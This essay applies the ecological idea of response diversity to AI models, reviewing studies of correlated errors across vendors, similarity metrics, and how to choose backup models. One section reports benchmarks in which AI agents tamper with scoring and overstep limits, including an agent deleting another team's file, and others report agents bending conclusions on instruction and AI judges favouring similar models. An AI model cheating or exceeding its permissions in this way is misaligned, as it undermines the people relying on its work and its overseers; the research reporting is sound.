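Species evolved their differences without anyone planning them, but the designers of a payment system or a power grid can't rely on such a process. In *Response diversity as a sustainability strategy*, Walker, Crépin and colleagues (2023) extend the concept from ecosystems to systems of all kinds, including supply chains, cities and banks, and argue that response diversity "must be actively designed and managed". Four of the 2003 paper's seven authors, including Elmqvist, also worked on this one. The new definition is broader than the 2003 one because it covers a system's responses to disruptions of every kind, and it is closer to the open-ended ability that Ross, Barros and colleagues would call response capacity.

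Variety at one scale can reduce variety at another. Walker and colleagues point out that individual banks diversified to protect themselves before the financial crisis of 2007–2008. But many used similar risk management models, so the sector as a whole lost response diversity. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) raises a similar concern about AI. It applies the ecological insurance principle to society's reliance on a few similar models, and warns that their shared mistakes could replace the scattered mistakes of many human decision-makers.

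### From species to models

A language model is a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and uses them to produce new text. A company that uses several language models to check invoices for fraud can illustrate how the ecological terms apply to AI.

| Ecology | AI models | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ecosystem function | A task | Catching fraudulent invoices |
| Functional group | The models that can do the task well enough | Five models that each catch 90% of frauds |
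| Disturbance | A change in inputs, incentives or supply | Invoices arrive in a new format |
| Response | The change in how well a model does the task | One model now catches only 60% |
| Functional compensation | Other models take over the work | The company switches to a model that still catches 88% |

A new invoice format changes the inputs. Incentives change when fraudsters learn that a model checks the invoices, because they can then profit from wording that misleads it. Supply changes when a data centre fails or a provider withdraws a model.

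A model's effect traits, such as how accurately it reads figures in a table, determine how well it does the task in normal conditions. Its response traits, such as how much irrelevant text lowers its accuracy or which data centre runs it, determine how its performance changes with conditions.

A brand name is neither kind of trait, since models from the same company may respond quite differently and models from different companies may respond alike. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although they knew of no publicly stated link between the two. Tieman and Markou (2026) apply the 2003 concept to groups of language models in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, and warn against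 treating models from different providers as independent.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Computer scientists worried about uniformity before the current generation of language models. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) define algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. They compare it to farming, where a single pathogen can destroy a field of identical crops.

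Kleinberg and Raghavan model two firms that hire one applicant each, in random order. Each firm takes the best remaining applicant on its list, which it can draw up itself or get from an algorithm that gives every firm the same list. Their main result is a proof that both firms may rationally choose a more accurate algorithm and yet make worse hires overall, even without a shock such as a pathogen.

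For example, suppose that only one of three applicants is suitable. A firm's own list ranks that person first 50% of the time, and second or third 25% of the time each. The algorithm ranks them first 60% of the time, and second or third 20% of the time each. Either firm improves its chances by using the algorithm, whatever the other does. But if both use it, one of them hires the suitable applicant 80% of the time, compared with 81% if both use their own lists. This is because when the first firm picks the wrong person, a second firm with its own list chooses from a separate ranking instead of taking the next name on the same one.

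Later theory is more reassuring. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than critics supposed, although several algorithms carry more information than one if each is as good as that one. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on the welfare lost to monoculture in a hiring market and finds no grave risk overall. That limit does not show what would happen if conditions suddenly changed, which is what matters for insurance.

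In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) widened the term to include algorithms that are similar but not identical. Their component-sharing hypothesis is that people will more often receive bad outcomes from every decision-maker if the decision-makers' systems share components, such as training data. To test it, they took the rate at which all the systems failed at once and divided it by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. If three employers each reject 20% of applicants and decide independently, 0.8% of applicants will be rejected by all three. If the actual figure is 4%, the ratio is 5. For the three grazing species that shared a heatwave risk, the ratio would be 50.

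In one set of experiments, sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike. Sharing a foundation model, a general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks, gave mixed results. Outcomes were more uniform when developers trained only a simple classifier on top of the shared model than when they adjusted the model itself. Models that share a component can therefore fail in the same way, but how similar their outcomes are also depends on how developers adapt that component.

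### Why different models may respond alike

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) rates the risk of monoculture as highest when every AI agent in a system runs on the same base model. It adds that different base models often have similar architectures, overlapping training data such as Common Crawl (a large public collection of web pages), and similar methods of training on human preferences. These similarities are plausible causes of monoculture, but the evidence for them is uneven.

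The evidence is strongest for shared data, because theory supports the experiments of Bommasani and colleagues. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) distinguish errors caused by an unrepresentative sample from errors caused by chance in training. Retraining on the same sample can help with chance errors, but an unrepresentative sample calls for more independent data.

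Suppose one invoice in 1,000 is of an unusual type, and a model learns from 1,000 randomly chosen invoices. The chance that its sample contains none of that type is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. If five models learn from the same sample, the chance that none of them has seen the unusual type is still 37%, but if they learn from five separate samples, it falls to 0.7%. Language models learn from far larger collections that partly overlap, so they fall between the two cases.

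The evidence is mixed on whether different architectures make models more diverse. Kim and colleagues compared pairs of models from a leaderboard of 349. When both models in a pair were wrong, those with the same base architecture gave the same wrong answer about 8 percentage points more often than otherwise comparable pairs. Such models may also share training data or an ancestor, so the architecture itself may not be the cause. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports that even switching to a different architecture, Mamba, may not be enough to increase diversity.

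After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, and that this trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which training on human preferences was associated with less varied output from a single model. Neither result shows how preference training alone affects the way different models respond to a change.

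Developers also train models on the outputs of other models. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that a model trained on a larger model's outputs can inherit its weaknesses, so different models may share the same weaknesses. Models may also get worse when they learn repeatedly from AI-generated text. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) examines whether a larger number of dissimilar models can slow this decline, using an index from biology to measure the effective number of distinct models.

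Shared suppliers are a different kind of common cause, because one supplier's failure can take models offline together even if they reason quite differently. Tieman and Markou reached 29 of the 38 models in their study through one gateway, OpenRouter, so a failure there would have cut off all 29, whatever their training. This was one study's setup, and tests of models' answers can't measure how often real services fail together.

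Walker and colleagues call this sort of problem "false response diversity". Their example is a fishing community whose members also repair and sell fishing gear. The extra trades look like a backup but depend on the same fish. For supply chains, Walker and colleagues think a variety of independent origins matters more than whether products are local or foreign. For AI models, the data centres and the gateway would have to be independent, as well as the companies selling access.

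### Measuring shared errors

Researchers usually compare models by giving them the same multiple-choice test. Suppose two models each answer 900 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly. They miss 55 of the same questions, and on 40 of those they choose the same wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, which is 40 out of 55, or 73%. Each question has three wrong options, so models that erred at random would agree a third of the time. On a test where most questions have ten options, they would agree about 13% of the time. But real errors are rarely random. If 70% of each model's errors fall on one wrong option and 15% on each of the others, two unconnected models would agree about 54% of the time.

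Error correlation depends only on whether the models are wrong on the same questions. If both have the same error rate, e, then

error correlation = (share of questions both get wrong − e²)/[e(1 − e)]

The correlation here is (0.055 − 0.01)/0.09, or 0.5. Independent models would share only 10 errors and have a correlation of 0. This measure is the closest to the r in the variance formula, but its value is the same whether two models give the same wrong answer or different wrong answers.

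Goel and colleagues devised a chance-adjusted measure of similarity that does make the distinction:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

The adjustment is necessary because two independent models with 90% accuracy agree on at least 81% of questions by both being right. In the example, the models are both right on 855 questions and give the same wrong answer on 40, so their observed agreement is 89.5%. Chance agreement, including random agreement on wrong answers, is 81.3%, which gives a similarity of 0.44. A similarity of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and a negative value means they agree less often.

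The full version uses the probability that each model assigns to every option. If one model gives two options 49% and 51%, and another gives them 51% and 49%, a comparison of first choices alone would make the models look completely different, even though their probabilities are almost identical.

Tieman and Markou object that this measure counts agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones, whereas a backup matters when something fails. Among cases where at least one model is wrong, they instead calculate how often both give the same wrong answer. To account for popular errors, they also use other models to estimate how likely models are to choose each wrong option.

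| Measure | The two models | Independent models with random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer when both are wrong | 73% | 33% |
| Error correlation | 0.50 | 0 |
| Chance-adjusted similarity | 0.44 | 0 |
| Same wrong answer when at least one is wrong | 28% | 1.8% |

### How the baseline changes the verdict

All four measures make these models look strongly connected, but the comparison assumes that every question is equally hard. Suppose instead that both models always get 800 easy questions right, and that each has an even chance on the other 200. Two unconnected models would then share 50 errors on average, so the 55 shared errors are only five more than expected, rather than 45. Among the hard questions, the error correlation is 0.1.

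Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found the same effect in real data. They reanalysed two sets of test results, one with 72 models and 14,042 questions and the other with 451 models and 11,994 questions. They used a method from educational testing in which the probability of a correct answer depends on the model's ability and the question's difficulty. Allowing for difficulty greatly reduced the apparent excess agreement, which for some pairs of models went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

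The measured correlation also depends on which models are in the sample. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models appeared uncorrelated, even though they probably share much of their design and training. The correlation among them emerged as the researchers added models from other companies. The method infers a question's difficulty from the models' errors, so a blind spot shared by every model in the sample looks like a hard question. This makes monoculture hardest to detect when all the models share the same blind spots.

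Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. They recommend that researchers justify their baseline and their choice of models and questions in advance, repeat the analysis with other reasonable baselines, and investigate any differences in the results.

The right baseline depends on the purpose of the comparison. To find out whether shared training caused the errors, it makes sense to adjust first for how difficult the cases were. A company that wants a backup model has less reason to adjust. If two models miss the same 55 fraudulent invoices, the company loses the money whether the models had similar training or the invoices were unusually convincing. The variance formula likewise counts how closely species fluctuate together, whatever the cause.

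### Testing models before and after a change

Even with an ideal baseline, a fixed test measures only how much models overlap in one environment. Response diversity is the variation in how they react when the environment changes, so measuring it requires testing the same models before and after a change. This is an inference from the 2003 definition and does not appear in the similarity studies.

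The following invented figures show why the difference matters. Two companies each use two models to catch fraudulent invoices, and a fraud gets through only if both miss it. The fraudsters then change their methods.

| Pair | Caught by each model before | Missed by both before | Caught by each model after | Missed by both after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 90%, 90% | 2% | 60%, 60% | 35% |
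| C and D | 90%, 90% | 5% | 60%, 88% | 9% |

All four models are equally accurate before the change, but A and B share fewer errors than C and D, so a fixed test would rank A and B as the better pair. After the change, A and B each lose 30 percentage points while D loses only two, so C and D let through about a quarter as many frauds as A and B.

Response divergence, which ecologists use to measure opposite responses, is zero for both pairs because no model improves. The protection comes from one resistant model, just as a tolerant species preserved a functional group in the diagram by Mori and colleagues. Another change might harm D but not C, so the result applies only to this kind of fraud.

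A broad fixed test is still useful because its questions cover many conditions. Low overlap on such a test is reason for some optimism, as is low correlation over ordinary years on a reef, but neither is strong evidence about conditions outside the observed range.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) comes close to the required test. It turns 100 school mathematics problems into 4,473 altered versions, using seven kinds of change with five levels each. Some versions contain spelling errors, irrelevant sentences or conflicting instructions, and others have no valid answer. A model "collapses" at the lowest level where its accuracy drops below 80% of its own score on the original problems. Using each model's own score as the baseline separates its response to the changes from its initial ability.

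OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash collapsed under the same two kinds of change, and at the same levels. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini also collapsed when the problems contained irrelevant or padded text, and it collapsed under conflicting instructions at level 2, while the other two did so at level 5. By this measure, o4-mini responded more like Google's model than like the other OpenAI model.

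The study covers only four older models and one type of task, and o4-mini was the stronger of the two OpenAI models to begin with. Collapse points are also a coarse measure. Under conflicting instructions, o4-mini and Gemini collapsed at the same level, but o4-mini scored 0.87 and Gemini 0.74 on a scale that gives more weight to heavily altered problems. Collapse points also don't show whether two models failed on the same problems, which determines whether one could have covered for the other. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), another study of altered inputs, found that the ranking of model families by robustness depended on the metric.

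A fuller test would record each model's answer to every item before and after several kinds of change. It would also repeat the unaltered items, because a model can give different answers to the same question. Testing changes in incentives would require people who try to mislead each model, since a fixed set of altered questions cannot adapt to its weaknesses. To test changes in supply, a company could cut off one provider and check whether the others can take over the work.

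### Where the analogy fails

Individual fish of the same species differ, so a heatwave may kill some and spare others. Copies of an AI model are identical and have the same weaknesses, although their answers may vary because models often choose their words partly at random. A thousand copies can do more work than one, but they add almost no protection against an input that misleads the model. Running copies in separate data centres does protect against a power failure.

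Updates also have no close equivalent in nature. A species usually changes over generations, and its populations may change in different ways, whereas a provider can replace the model behind an online service for all its users at once. The change can correct a weakness or introduce a new one within a day, and it can make earlier measurements of response diversity out of date. Companies that run their own copy of a model can delay an update, which keeps some variety among users but may leave old faults in place.

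Operators can also switch models deliberately. On a reef, surviving grazers need time to multiply before they can replace the ones that died, but a prepared company can redirect its work to another model within minutes. It can also keep a model in reserve that is slightly worse in normal conditions but resists a particular threat. To switch, the company first has to notice that its current model is failing, which is harder when the model gives confident wrong answers than when it goes offline.

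Preparing backups costs money. Walker and colleagues recommend backup systems with "some deliberate variation", but warn that efforts to improve efficiency tend to eliminate them because their benefits are uncertain and may come much later. Backups also need spare capacity, as they do on a reef. If many companies choose the same backup model, its provider may not have enough computing power when they all switch at once.

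## Evidence on whether AI models from different companies respond differently

A backup AI model is useful only if it keeps working when the main one fails, and choosing one from a different company doesn't guarantee that. On multiple-choice tests, models from different companies often give the same wrong answers. On longer tasks, their behaviour varies widely, sometimes even between models of the same brand. Most of this evidence compares models under fixed conditions, whereas response diversity is about how differently they respond when conditions change.

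### The same wrong answers

Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models using two public leaderboards and a set of job applications. The models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B. Most of the 349 models on the Hugging Face leaderboard were open models, many of them adapted from Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, so they represent far fewer independent designs.

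| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same answer when both are wrong | Same answer if errors were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face, and 97.5% of pairs on HELM, agreed more often than random errors would.

Models from the same company agreed on only slightly more of their shared errors than otherwise comparable pairs from different companies. The difference was 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face, slightly less than the effect of a shared architecture, and 2.2 points on HELM. Accuracy had a larger effect than company on HELM, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on about 14 points more of their shared errors than two average models did. On Hugging Face, the effect of accuracy was about 5 points. Replacing one of two good models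 from the same company with an equally good one from another company should therefore reduce agreement only slightly.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend with their chance-adjusted measure of similarity. They divided 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, including versions of Llama, Google's Gemma and 01.AI's Yi, into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy in all 14 subjects of one test and in most tasks of another. A different measure, based on the distance between two models' probabilities, showed no clear trend, but it does not adjust for accuracy.

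Goel and colleagues ran a small check on architecture. They compared two Falcon models, one with the usual transformer architecture and one with Mamba, against Llama and Mistral models of similar accuracy. Among models trained to follow instructions, the Falcon transformer had a similarity of 0.16 to 0.17 with the other brands, and the Mamba version only 0.06 to 0.07. This suggests that changing the architecture may make models respond more differently, which is more encouraging than the conclusion they drew. They stressed that the two Falcon models resembled each other (0.11) more than the Mamba version resembled the other brands, which suggests that shared training matters more than architecture. Both readings are possible because they tested only one Mamba design.

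These models are now old, but the pattern has persisted. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested failed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. Across those questions, the share of models choosing the most popular wrong answer ranged from about 23%, roughly what random choice would produce, to 100%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a legal question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

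### Why better models might agree more

Models can agree more on errors as their accuracy rises, even if they share no blind spots. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the answer key is wrong for 20 of them. Every model gives the correct answer to those 20, and the test marks it as an error. On the other 980 questions, which have four options each, the models err independently and at random.

| Error rate on the 980 sound questions | Questions both models "miss" | Same answer on those |
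|---|---|---|
| 40% | 177 | 41% |
| 5% | 22 | 93% |

The better models agree on nearly all their shared errors because they have few real errors left. Ambiguous and misleading questions could have a similar effect. This example doesn't show how much of the real trend comes from faulty questions, but it means a rising agreement rate is weak evidence that companies' models are converging on the same flaws.

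Researchers disagree about how much question difficulty explains the results. Goel and colleagues grouped questions by how many models answered them correctly and found about the same similarity at every level, with a slight increase for the hardest questions. They concluded that difficulty does not account for the trend. But when Jo and colleagues built difficulty into their baseline, much of the excess agreement on HELM disappeared. Either the models were close to independent, or the baseline treated their shared blind spots as question difficulty.

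A company choosing a backup model can partly avoid this dispute by testing models on its own work, where it can carefully check which answers are right.

### Twenty employers and twenty models

To see what shared errors might do in practice, Kim and colleagues had 20 models from Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. They then simulated employers who each interview the quarter of applicants that their model rated highest.

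If 20 employers each interviewed a random quarter of applicants, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews. When the employers used a variety of models, about 20% got none, which is what would happen if five or six employers chose at random. If all 20 used one model for the same job, they would interview the same people, and 75% would get none. Using different models therefore prevented most of the exclusion that a single model would cause.

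Random ranking is a poor ideal, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, because some applicants are unsuitable and every employer should reject them. Exclusion was slightly higher when employers all bought from one company, or chose only among the companies' newest models, than when they picked models at random. Both increases were small compared with the increase when every employer used the same model.

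The results changed when each employer could hire only one person and each applicant could accept only one job. Employers were least likely to hire the applicants people rated best when all employers used the same model. They did best with the newest model from each of the five companies. Those models were more alike than a random selection, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

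Successful applicants got jobs they preferred more often when every employer used the same model, because an applicant wanted by one employer was wanted by all and could choose among them. But applying widely helped less. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to find a job under a single model, compared with seven times as likely when employers ranked applicants at random.

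Kim and colleagues found that when models from different companies rated résumés, the errors of a typical pair had a correlation of about 0.65. They calculated each error as the difference between the model's rating and a person's. If that person was unusually harsh on one résumé, every model would appear to overrate it, so some of the correlation may come from the human ratings.

### Forecasting the same events

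The similarity between different companies' models is a more serious problem in forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of each of 568 events. The questions came from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and the outcomes were already known. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, and Gemini's errors had a correlation of 0.75 with GPT-4o's and 0.74 with Claude's.

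The models might have learned some of the outcomes in training, so Spiro repeated the analysis without the 27% of questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence. The average correlation rose only from 0.77 to 0.78. Spiro concluded that the models act as "a single oracle with noise" instead of three independent sources.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the correlation alone, because all forecasters face the same outcomes. Suppose two people forecast 100 tosses of a fair coin, and both correctly give heads a 50% chance every time. Both have an error of −0.5 when the coin lands heads and +0.5 when it lands tails. Their errors have a correlation of 1, although neither is biased and nobody could have made a better forecast.

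To separate bad luck from shared mistakes, let U be the variance of the errors that the best possible forecasts would have, and D the variance of each model's departures from those forecasts. If r is the correlation between two models' departures, and the departures are unrelated to luck, then

error correlation = (U + rD)/(U + D)

Even when r is zero, the result is positive because both models share U.

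Spiro's figures allow a rough estimate of r. The average squared error, or Brier score, was 0.084 for the Metaculus community and between 0.161 and 0.183 for the models. If the community's forecasts were the best possible, U would be about 0.084. The variance of the models' errors, after subtracting their average bias, was about 0.162, so D would be about 0.078. Models with unrelated departures would have an error correlation of about 0.52. The observed correlation of 0.77 implies that r is about 0.5.

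This is still a substantial correlation. The formula for the effective number of independent members treats three models with this correlation as equivalent to about one and a half independent ones. But the correlation reflects shared ignorance as well as shared bias. Community members could follow the news while a question was open, whereas the models received only its title and background. If an unexpected resignation decided an election, all three models would miss it even if they didn't share a bias.

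All three models overestimated how often events would happen, Claude by 7 percentage points, GPT-4o by 12 and Gemini by 14. These average errors are better evidence of a common bias than the correlation, which measures only how errors vary around each model's own average.

Spiro also compares the correlation with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The comparison is fair only if the human figures come from the same yes-or-no questions, since the luck in how each question turned out would then affect people's errors too.

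### Whether the bias has reached people

If people adopt the models' forecasts, human judgement could also become less varied. Spiro tested this with 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Community forecasts tended to move towards the forecasts the models would have produced, but also towards the eventual outcome. After allowing for the movement towards the outcome, a 10-point gap between the models and the community was associated with a shift of only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant.

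The study was too small to rule out an influence. It had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and its data are compatible with any shift from 0.3 points away from the models to 0.7 points towards them. Metaculus forecasters were also far more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy the models' forecasts. Less experienced people might defer to a model more readily.

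Across five topics, the correlation between people's and models' patterns of bias, meaning which topics they tended to get wrong, was 0.87 before ChatGPT and −0.28 afterwards. Spiro suggests that the models learned existing human biases from their training data. This is plausible, but neither correlation was statistically significant, and the later one was based on only 60 questions.

### Large differences in cheating

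Models differ much more in tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. For each of 20 models, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* records the share of runs in which the agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary to reach a goal. In one case, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

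In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the developer seems to matter. But Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, which is much closer to GPT-6.2 Astra's rate than to Gemini 3.8 Flash's, so a model's brand can be a poor guide to how often it cheats.

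The rate at which two models both fail can't exceed the lower of their individual failure rates. If GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash attempted the same tasks, both could cheat on at most 0.8% of them on average. Two models that each cheat in 8% of runs could cheat together anywhere from 0% to 8% of the time, and their average rates alone aren't enough to narrow that range.

The figures also show how models behave when they can cheat, but not how each model's behavior changes as the temptation grows. Similarly, a survey of the species present on a hot reef doesn't show how each species responds to heat. To measure the models' responses, researchers could give them the same tasks with and without an easy shortcut and compare the results.

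### Different methods, similar conclusions

Agents from different companies can also approach a task differently and reach similar results. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Code (using Opus 4.7) and OpenAI's Codex (using GPT 5.5) the same survey data and asked them whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each agent completed the study 20 times, with no memory of its earlier attempts. The researchers compared the agents with human teams that had analysed the same data.

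| | Average analyses per attempt or team | Estimates compatible with no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 77% |
| Codex | 18 | 61% |
| 20 human teams | 16 | 59% |

Codex used ordinary linear regression in 95% of its attempts and never used logistic regression, a method for yes-or-no outcomes. Claude Code used each method in 70% of its attempts. Their estimates were still mostly close to each other's and to the human teams'. Both differed from the human teams in the same direction on a combined measure of support for social policy, possibly because both tended to construct the measure in the same way.

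Alizadeh and colleagues also changed the instructions to give the agents an anti-immigration point of view. Both agents altered their methods, but neither changed its overall estimates or conclusions. The two showed little response diversity to this change, but it wasn't needed because both conclusions held, as when two species both tolerate heat.

Another instruction told the agent to look for results that supported the hypothesis. The share of Claude Code's attempts that concluded the hypothesis was supported rose from 10% to 90%, although the estimates hardly changed. A second agent could protect against this only if the same instruction didn't sway it too. Comparing the two agents' statistical methods would not show whether the instruction had swayed the second agent, because the failure was in how the first agent interpreted its results.

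People can add their own variety when they use AI tools. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) examined 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website, between 2019 and mid-2026. After ChatGPT appeared, the wording of the code within each contest became more alike, but the similarity of the underlying approaches did not change significantly.

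The random seed is a striking example. It is an arbitrary number that makes a program's random steps repeatable, and programmers had long favoured 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. The share of seeded programs using 42 grew by about 0.3 percentage points a month before ChatGPT and 1.2 points a month afterwards, and reached 91.9% in May 2026. (Burtch's text gives the later rate as 0.92, but the regression table shows that this is the increase in the rate.)

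Burtch suggests that contestants choose the overall approach themselves and leave minor details to the AI. Approaches were somewhat more similar in contests where more of the code appeared to be AI-written, but this link was about half as strong as the one for wording. Kaggle also rewards contestants for beating one another, which encourages them to try something different. The study therefore provides little evidence about how much different companies' models differ, but it suggests that people using similar tools won't necessarily reach the same solution.

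### One change, many models

A more direct way to test response diversity is to make the same change for every model and compare the effects, as Golsefid did with altered mathematics problems. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) reports a similar test of 45 models from many companies. Parikh gave each model 20 choices between two reasonable options, such as naming a cat Luna or Willow. Each choice was put both as a neutral question and as a statement ending in "right?", and Parikh measured how much more often the model chose the stated option than it did when asked neutrally.

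The effect ranged from a 32-percentage-point increase in agreement to a 32-point decrease. Response divergence, which compares the largest effects in opposite directions, was therefore at its maximum of 1. However, most of the difference between the major brands was a difference between older and newer models.

| Family | Effect in early models | Effect in recent models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | +4 | −28 |
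| Claude (Anthropic) | +7 | −32 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | +16 | −11 |

The effects within each column all have the same sign, so divergence is zero. Three recent models from three companies would provide less variety on this measure than an old and a new model from one company.

The models also responded alike when Parikh replaced "right?" with "maybe?". Agreement rose above the neutral level in all 45 models, by an average of 19.6 points. "Maybe?" also weakens the claim, so the models may have been agreeing with a more modest statement. And because neither option was correct, more agreement doesn't necessarily mean worse performance.

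In another of Parikh's tests, where failures are clearer, a user pressured the model in short conversations, for instance by insisting that 5 × 9 is 54 or by begging for a backdated doctor's note. The oldest third of the 38 models gave in 43% of the time, compared with 23% for models released since mid-2025. The company mattered more for how a model held its position than for whether it gave in. Anthropic's models tended to name the user's feelings and offer an alternative, while Google's were more likely to cite their own nature or rules. These differences in style would make two models' transcripts look different without making either model a better backup.

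Coding agents responded differently depending on both the company and the surrounding software. In Parikh's test, a user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. Codex went along without mentioning the contradiction in all six runs, and Claude Code never did. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in three of six runs in Google's coding tool and in all six in another. A company choosing a coding agent therefore needs to test the whole product as well as the model inside it.

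Six runs are too few to give a precise failure rate. An agent that never fails in six independent runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 39%, and these runs repeated the same few scenarios. The difference between Claude Code and Codex is large enough to be worth considering when choosing a pair, but anyone doing so would need to confirm it on their own tasks.

### Choosing a backup by its measured response

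The right backup depends on how a company will use it. If the backup will replace the main model, it needs to perform well alone under the conditions that made the main model fail. If both models will check every case, they should rarely fail on the same one. Low error correlation is not enough for either purpose, as in the following case, where the main model misses 10% of fraudulent invoices.

| Backup | Frauds the backup misses | Error correlation with the main model | Frauds both miss |
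|---|---|---|---|
| X | 30% | 0 | 3.0% |
| Y | 10% | 0.2 | 2.8% |

Y shares more errors with the main model but is better as a replacement and as a second check. This agrees with the hiring simulation, in which employers did best with accurate models that were somewhat alike. The company should repeat the comparison under the changes it is most worried about, such as a new invoice format, because Y might lose its advantage. It should test deliberate attacks separately, because the same attack can work on models from different companies.

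Rare joint failures are hard to measure. If two models never fail together in 300 independent test cases, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. A company that handles a million invoices a year might want to test many more cases, including unusual ones that a random sample would probably leave out.

Parikh's conversational tests cost a median of three cents per model, and the tests of coding agents cost about two dollars per combination of model and software. A company could afford to repeat tests like these whenever a provider updates its model. Kim and colleagues urge leaderboard operators to publish the correlations between models, which they can calculate from answers they already collect.

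Adding more models and taking a vote may not help. In the Colombian law benchmark, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Fifteen models with independent errors would have reached a correct majority about 98% of the time even if each were right on only 75% of questions. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, so the models did differ, but it was hard to know which one to trust.

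A company might ask another AI model to decide when to switch, but that model can share the errors it is supposed to catch. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it themselves. Goel and colleagues tested nine judges, and all of them gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Checking a sample of answers against known outcomes, or having people review them, gives a more independent signal.

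### The limits of training on the same data

Buyers can only choose among existing models, but developers could try to build models that fail together less often. Cohen and colleagues examine how far this is possible when all the models learn from the same dataset. They study simple classifiers, which sort cases into two categories, so their results apply to language models only by analogy.

The most reliable method is to train each model on a separate sample, which makes their errors on any particular case independent. But three models then need three times as much data for each to be as accurate as before.

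Retraining on the same data needs no extra examples, but it helps only with errors that come from chance in training, such as the order of the examples. Cohen and colleagues prove that the risk of a joint error among models retrained this way can fall exponentially as the number of models grows, if the training method is replicable. A replicable method usually produces the same model from different samples when the random choices stay the same, so the differences between its models come mostly from those choices.

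A developer can reduce errors that come from gaps in the data by collecting more data. In the earlier example, a sample of 1,000 invoices had a 37% chance of containing none of an unusual type. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4.6 times as many invoices, and reducing it to 0.1% takes about 6.9 times as many. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the data required must grow this way, in proportion to the logarithm of 1/γ, where γ is the acceptable risk that every model fails on a particular case.

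Adding models does not remove this requirement. A model that must be wrong on no more than 1% of cases can't treat many unfamiliar invoices as special just to be safe. Each model could guess at a few, but the guesses of fewer than 50 such models would together cover less than half of the possibilities. If the unusual type is absent from the data, there would still be at least an even chance that all of the models miss it.

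The amount of data required grows only logarithmically, so each tenfold reduction in risk adds the same amount, about 2.3 times the original sample. But the extra invoices have to be independent of the first ones. Collecting more from the same customers, or from another public archive that leaves out the same type, would enlarge the dataset without making the models safer.
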